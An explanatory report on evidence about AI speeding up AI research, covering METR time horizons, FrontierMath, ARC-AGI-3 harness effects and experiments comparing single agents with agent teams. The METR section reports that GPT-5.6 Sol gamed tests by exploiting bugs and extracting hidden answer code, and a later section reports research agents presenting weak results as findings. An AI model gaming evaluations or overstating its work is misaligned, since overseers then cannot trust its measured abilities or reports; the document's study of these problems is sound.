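Laboratories report that AI now does much of their programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once used chatbots for short pieces of code, and later had agents that could write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic says its Claude models write 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent. The amount of code per person has risen eightfold.

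Even if these figures mean that programming is eight times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by less, because programming is only part of the work. If programming took 40% of a researcher's time and everything else stayed the same, the overall speedup by Amdahl's law would be 1/(0.6 + 0.4/8), or about 1.5 times. Some of the additional code may also not be useful.

Spending is another indicator. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers clearly find the agents useful enough to run heavily, but the chart does not measure how much faster the agents help them make discoveries.

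The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a more direct test. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, though it considered the estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions.

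That result fits a comparison in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which likens an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have remarked that agents get only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a laboratory that starts using agents may see a burst of progress that ends once the easy improvements have been made. The next generation of agents would have to find harder improvements to keep up the pace. The contest started the agents after most of the easy improvements had been made, so it is a demanding test of that ability but a poor guide to how much agents help with ordinary research.

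If AI sharply accelerated its own development, the capabilities of new models should improve faster. Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

In the real data, the estimated rate of progress rose 1.95-fold from about April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold set for counting a change as an acceleration. Reasoning models, which human researchers developed, probably account for some of the faster progress after September 2024, but the speed-up began several months before they appeared. To tell whether AI caused a similar jump in future, a laboratory will need records of who or what made the discoveries behind it.

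## Tests of single AI systems

In 2026, how the best models compare with human specialists depends heavily on the kind of work. This comparison bears on timing because, if a single superintelligent machine were far off, the best models should still lose clearly to specialists on most intellectual work. On some of the hardest tests whose answers a program can check, models have gone from failing to nearly perfect scores within about a year. They do much worse on work that requires judging what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

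### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

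1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software that gives it tools.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored without really doing the task.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

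The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes s about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have a 95% horizon of less than four minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure them accurately.

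A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon does not apply to every kind of two-hour task. METR compares it with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time, because its human testers have never seen the project before.

Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them. The measure therefore excludes the kind of work on which a network can most easily outperform a single machine, so it is a fairly good test of the single-machine route to superhuman intelligence.

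### From three hours to at least sixteen

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series in the table. The last figure comes directly from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
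| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measurement) | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in August 2025 because METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three months, compared with an average of every seven months since 2019.

The recent figures are very uncertain, though. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So the last entry is a lower bound, and nobody can use it to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down.

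Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. A 50% success rate is very useful when someone checks each result and discards the failures, but it is far too low for work that goes straight to a customer. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page of the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, includes an estimate that such work needs a success rate of 95% to 99.9%. At 50% per step, a five-step job like the financial report described earlier would succeed only about 3% of the time if nobody caught the mistakes.

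Two re-analyses in late 2026 suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias in the doubling time that would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

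*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take people longer are correspondingly harder for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Much of the tenfold growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this range, so it was probably easier to achieve than it looks. Growth since o1 has been on longer tasks, where difficulty rises more steeply with length.

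A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin quoted METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He also argued that METR had timed too few people and that the sample was biased. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields from computer use to self-driving and found that horizons grew at similar rates but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

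### Why the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

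METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best models of the time.

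The problem is likely to get worse, because more capable models are better at finding flaws in a test. Finding them takes a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure.

METR published its next large set of results on 20 November 2026. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at programming.

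### FrontierMath

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI.

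The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, according to Digital Applied (2026). Scores rose for all models, probably because correct answers had been marked wrong under the old answer key, and the ranking stayed much the same. The corrections explain some of the improvement, but scores had already risen from 5% to 38% on the uncorrected problems.

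OpenAI's role in the benchmark is another reason for caution. It paid for FrontierMath, and before the correction it had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should have done better on those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though the difference is not statistically significant.

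Each problem's author already knows the answer. A nearly perfect score therefore shows that a model can match specialists in many branches of mathematics, which no single mathematician could do, but it cannot measure how far the model surpasses those specialists.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the surrounding software

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

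ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model also scored 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it may have to work out again whatever it left out. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier part of a long conversation.

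| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

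Older models gain from better software too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% under standard conditions. The company is reporting on its own product, but if the figure is even roughly right, July's models could already do much of what seemed new in September.

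It seems fair to credit most of the game-playing skill to the model, because OpenAI's harness contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its own reasoning, which human players do without help. However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and a model that needs outside software to remember its reasoning is not a complete machine by itself. Either way, Astra with a better memory is still one agent, not a network. A low score may reflect the harness, which a developer can fix in weeks without training a new model.

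ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Even so, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is far more complex.

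### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on work that no program can score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for chips and full web access to write a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

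The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions similar to those of the original authors. Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had invented or hand-picked, then presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

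Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, so the result describes the state of the art in mid-2026, not a lasting limit. But both papers were weak enough that even a more lenient reviewer would have rejected them.

Models also did poorly on open-ended tasks in two METR tests from November 2026. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the NeurIPS experiment, told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

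OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that agents' success varied widely across ordinary research tasks. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

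### Whether the gap is closing

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his AI newsletter, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and reports that Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress. Both were responding partly to METR's investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that figure very uncertain. The index behind the speed estimate consists of tasks that are easy to check, and the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

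Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the tests don't measure what matters. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's outsiders, which explains some of the gap but not all of it. Naam says the gap is growing.

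OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these rates, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on the benchmarks. But the same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October. These estimates are rough, since each curve rests on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. If they are right, agents are completing many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

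The evidence therefore does not support confidence that a single superintelligent machine is far off, because AI systems have overcome too many barriers within months, including some that test designers expected to last. It also doesn't establish that one is near. Ten years' work by just one of the experts in the DeepMind definition is about 20,000 hours, 1,250 times the longest horizon that METR could measure reliably in May 2026, and no existing test covers open-ended work on anything like that scale.

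The failures also matter for the network route, which needs members with different weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and nearly every failure recurred, although a different company had trained the model. Their agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted the drafts over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

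## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Anthropic's Claude Research is a well-known success for teams of agents. A lead agent divides a question among other copies of the model, which research the parts at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

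That result alone can't show whether the teamwork helped, because a single agent also tends to do better when it can write more before it answers. To separate the two effects, experimenters give the team and the single agent the same total number of tokens. Each token uses computation and costs money, however many agents share the writing.

Equal budgets do not make a comparison between a team and a single agent fair in every respect. Ten agents writing at the same time finish sooner than one agent writing the same amount, and the count often leaves out the text that agents have to read. Equal budgets test whether organisation adds anything by itself, but unequal budgets are also informative, because giving the team more tests whether it can use resources that one agent could not. A network could reach superhuman intelligence before a single machine for either reason.

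### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the members work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all members discuss the task with one another until they agree.
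- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets members exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six benchmarks. All arrangements had the same tools and instructions, and in the main experiments every member of a team ran the same model. Anthropic withdrew one model before they could test it on two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

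| Benchmark | Work | Success of one agent | Success of best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | +9% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% (independent) | +2% |
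| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | −39% |

The table makes teams look better than they were overall, since it lists only the best of the four designs for each benchmark. Averaged over all designs and benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Independent teams succeeded on only 17% of PlanCraft tasks, 70% fewer than single agents did.

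The contrast between finance and PlanCraft comes mainly from how well the work divides. In a financial analysis, one agent can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent went through these sources one at a time and covered fewer of them. In PlanCraft, an agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on a grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and one to the crafting. The extra agents contributed nothing, and their messages used tokens the team needed for planning.

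The finance result supports the financial-report example that Tomašev and colleagues gave for the patchwork AGI hypothesis. But Kim and colleagues' agents all had the same tools and underlying model. They gained by covering more sources, and the experiment did not test whether agents with different abilities can make up for one another's weaknesses.

Teams also tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best in the statistical checks. As models improve, single agents will pass 45% on more tasks, and teams will lose their advantage there. Networks could still help on problems that require superhuman intelligence, because single agents fail at nearly all of those. But a team doesn't always help when a single agent's success rate is low. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded on only 34% of tasks, and centralised teams still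 did 19% worse.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. On combinations left out of the fit, it accounts for about 37% of the variation. A much simpler formula with only ability, tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full formula is better at ranking designs, picking the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases left out, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used in the fit, and the formula was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new kind of work.

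Two weaknesses limit what the experiment can show about how teams and single agents compare on equal budgets. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only 20 tasks per combination, so any one result there could be wrong by 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also say in one place that teams and single agents had equal token budgets, but in another that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. If the teams did use more, part of their gain in finance came from the extra tokens.

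### The growth of message traffic

Kim and colleagues counted turns, each of which is one exchange of reasoning and response. Single agents took 7 turns on average, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. The averages fit the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team therefore multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3 (2^1.724). Each member takes more turns than before, although it has a smaller share of the work. Ten agents would need about 157 turns. If the budget stays fixed, each turn has to become shorter, and Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents each member has too little left for its own reasoning.

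That limit is less firm because the number of turns depends on how the agents are arranged as well as how many there are. Teams of three took 11 turns when the agents worked independently and 26 when they held discussions. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members.

Software projects show a similar pattern. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. The total rose throughout, even while the average was falling. For example, if one agent needed 100,000 tokens and each of eight agents needed 40,000, the average would fall by 60% but the total would more than triple.

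Eight may not be the best team size, because this part of the study measured cost and not quality. Wu and colleagues also designed a team with specialised roles in which most messages go through a coordinator. It did about as well as existing designs for a similar number of tokens but took longer to finish, which removes one of the main reasons to use a team.

### Multi-step questions at equal budgets

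Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. When one agent sends another a summary, the summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material it came from. If I stands for the amount of information that a text gives about the answer, then

I(answer; full material) ≥ I(answer; message)

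This rule, called the data processing inequality, implies that an ideal agent with the full material does at least as well as one with only the message. Real agents are not ideal, and the inequality does not account for the effort of finding what matters. A student with one evening to prepare may learn more from a good summary than from the whole book, even though the book contains everything in the summary.

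Tran and Kiela tested the idea on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. They used four models, from Qwen3-30B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set limits of 100 to 10,000 tokens for reasoning, which each team had to share among its members. The table gives the average accuracy of a single agent and three of the five team designs. In the sequence, each agent passes its results to the next. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

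| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequence | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Several teams did better than a single agent at a limit of 100 tokens, but that was too few for either teams or single agents to produce useful reasoning. At every higher limit, a single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Debate and the ensemble nearly caught up at 5,000 tokens and above, because single agents hardly improved after the first 1,000. In one case, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single agent 41.9%, but the difference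 was within the margin of error.

Although the token limits were equal, single agents usually stopped well short of the limit and used fewer tokens than any of the teams, so the comparison favored the teams. Tran and Kiela also removed the limit and tried several versions of Gemini. Better models improved the results of both the single agent and the sequence of agents, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

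The sequence caught up with the single agent only when Tran and Kiela damaged the text. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the text with random words, but the sequence was clearly better at 70%. Replacing words with a blank symbol had a similar effect. Deleting words did not put the sequence ahead at the heaviest level, and adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not do so at any level. Of these changes, adding irrelevant sentences probably comes closest to the messy files an agent handles in practice, so the experiment only weakly supports using teams on such files.

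A team might still contribute correct answers that a single agent misses. In one comparison on 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the sequence were both right on 265, only the single agent on 124, only the sequence on 72, and neither on 714. The single agent therefore scored 33%. A judge that always recognised the right answer could have scored 39% by choosing between the two. Some of that gain would probably also come from running the single agent twice, since its answers can vary between attempts.

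### Effective team size

The value of a second opinion depends on how often it differs from the first. Suppose that N agents each make an estimate with the same variance v (a measure of the typical error), and that the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The average of the N estimates has the variance

v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent estimates has the variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective team size:

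n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty agents count as thirty independent agents if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.57, they count as 30/17.53, or about 1.7, and doubling the team to sixty adds only 0.02. At that ρ, a team of any size counts as no more than 1/0.57, or about 1.75, independent agents.

The figure of 0.57 comes from an experiment. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fitted it to teams of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that debated difficult arithmetic problems. (The "7B" means seven billion parameters.) They tested teams of up to 30 agents on these problems and on two sets of multiple-choice questions. All agents answered once and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions:

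- In the debate condition, agents saw the other members' answers.
- In the self-correction condition, they saw only their own previous answer.
- In the placebo condition, they saw answers of similar length to unrelated questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also let the correlation vary with team size, using the formula ρ = c/N^β. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective team size has a ceiling of 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team. With Qwen2.5-7B, the effective size either had a ceiling or grew more slowly than the team in every condition. On multiple-choice questions, thirty debaters gave hardly more variety than one agent.

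Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted the formula to teams of two, three and five agents and used it to predict the effective size of teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen and at most 12% for the two other small models. A developer could therefore run trials with up to five agents to estimate the effective size of a team of 30 before paying for it.

Debate has a ceiling because agents copy one another. Suppose that each time an agent in the minority reads an answer from a colleague in the majority, it adopts that answer with probability a. If it reads k such answers in each of t rounds, the chance that it still disagrees at the end is (1 − a)^(k × t). With a at 10%, 35% of the original disagreement remains whether agents read five answers in each of two rounds or two answers in each of five. In the experiments, teams with the same product of k and t reached similar levels of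 agreement, though less reliably with only one round. Spreading the same amount of reading over more rounds therefore does little to preserve variety.

### What debate adds to looking again

On the arithmetic problems, thirty agents that debated gave as much variety as about 1.8 independent agents, while thirty that only re-examined their own work gave as much as about 6. Accuracy was nearly the same. Self-correction raised it by 18.2 percentage points, from about 10%, and debate raised it by 16.4. Across all three sets of questions, any difference in accuracy between the two methods was smaller than 5 points.

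In the placebo condition, agents that saw irrelevant answers behaved much like agents that saw their own answers. The result was the same with a model about four times as large. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that, in teams of identical models, the benefit usually credited to debate comes from looking at the problem again, which a single agent can also do.

Effective team size measures how varied a team's answers are, not how good they are. The self-correcting teams had more than three times the variety of the debating teams but were hardly more accurate, because many of the extra answers were just different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna compared only whether answers were right or wrong, every condition had a hard ceiling. Agreement is also not a defect in a team that is usually right. The formula describes teams whose members all answer the same question, so it sets no limit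 on a team that divides a project into different parts.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these results come from models far weaker than the best ones of 2026. The formula for effective team size holds for any model, but the correlation has to be measured for each one. So far, it has been higher in more capable models. When copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters debated, the ceiling was 1.0 independent agents on the multiple-choice task and 1.3 on the arithmetic task, lower than for the small version. Five copies of a model trained to reason at length were equivalent to 1.02 independent agents. A newer model from Google's cheap Flash-Lite series, still not a frontier model, had ceilings of 1.05 and 1.16 on the two tasks tested.

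Some evidence points in the other direction, because stronger models are better at using what other agents write. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested discussions among one to eight copies of a model. Each agent read the whole conversation and added to it, and after three rounds the first agent gave the final answer. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy only fell as the team grew. With models of 70 or 72 billion, it often rose at first and then fell.

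In one test on abstract algebra, teams of two, four and eight copies of Qwen2.5-72B scored 61%, 73% and 65%. Li and colleagues added neutral filler to keep the length of the text constant, so longer conversations alone do not explain the drop from four agents to eight. But the drop amounts to four answers out of 51, since each score comes from 17 questions asked three times. The result is more convincing because scores also rose and then fell with other subjects and with a different style of discussion, although the best team size varied.

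Li and colleagues found that these conversations did especially badly on long mathematical problems. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, a single agent that reasoned step by step did far better. A chain of agents broke the argument into fragments, and no agent put them back together or corrected the accumulated errors. But in philosophy, one model's accuracy recovered at eight agents because enough of them repeated the right answer to outweigh earlier mistakes.

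Mixing models from different companies can also reduce the correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models of similar size in equal numbers. The table shows the ceilings on effective team size, calculated as 1/c.

| Task | Copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult multiple choice (MMLU-Hard) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Difficult arithmetic (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
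| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Of the measures they tested, only mixing models raised the ceiling by any amount when agents debated, and it did so by about half. Models from three companies together still counted as fewer than three independent agents. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which a research agent built on another company's model repeated nearly every failure.

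Mixing stronger and weaker models can lower a team's score. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Those without one scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. In all three companies' model families, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. These tests covered only one kind of task, but they suggest that a network cannot rely on a brilliant organiser to make up for mediocre members. That casts some doubt on Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that a smarter organiser could suddenly make a patchwork of agents generally intelligent.

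### When splitting a budget pays

Chips that run ten agents could instead give one agent ten times as long to think. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when each choice is better. They considered yes-or-no questions and agents that do slightly better than chance. Suppose that one agent's edge over chance grows as B^β when it has a budget of B. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for correlation.) If N agents share the budget, each has an edge of (B/N)^β. Suppose also that combining N votes multiplies the edge by N^s. The team's edge is then proportional to

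(B/N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s − β)

More agents help only if s is greater than β, meaning that organising agents has to improve results faster than letting one agent think for longer.

The value of s depends on how similar the agents' errors are and how much they lose in communication. In one example, agents vote in groups of three and pass the results up to further groups of three. If their votes are independent, each layer multiplies a small edge over chance by 1.5, which makes s about 0.37 (ln 1.5/ln 3). If all three share the same outcome half of the time, the multiplier falls to 1.25 and s to 0.20. With β at 0.3, the independent team does better than a single agent with the same budget, and the correlated team does worse.

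If messages between layers also lose a quarter of the signal, the multiplier falls to 1.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. The edge then shrinks at every layer, and a large enough team does no better than guessing. This sudden change from growth to collapse is the phase transition in the paper's title.

Liu and colleagues also explain why a team would need layers. A coordinator that can take in a million tokens can read at most 500 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A coordinator without this limit would do best to read everything itself.

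The theory was confirmed only in artificial simulations, and most useful AI systems perform far better than chance at their tasks. Still, the condition s > β helps make sense of the experiments with real models. Training a model to reason at length increases what it gains from a larger budget, which raises β and makes it harder for a team to compete. Running copies of the same model keeps their errors correlated, which lowers s.

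### Teams with more to spend

Teams of agents look better in products than in the experiments with equal budgets. Besides Claude Research, Epoch AI cites Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro as more capable and reliable than single copies of the same models. Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel on the same problem. OpenAI's researchers on multi-agent systems contributed to the system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though Epoch AI notes that the problems may have been easier than usual that year.

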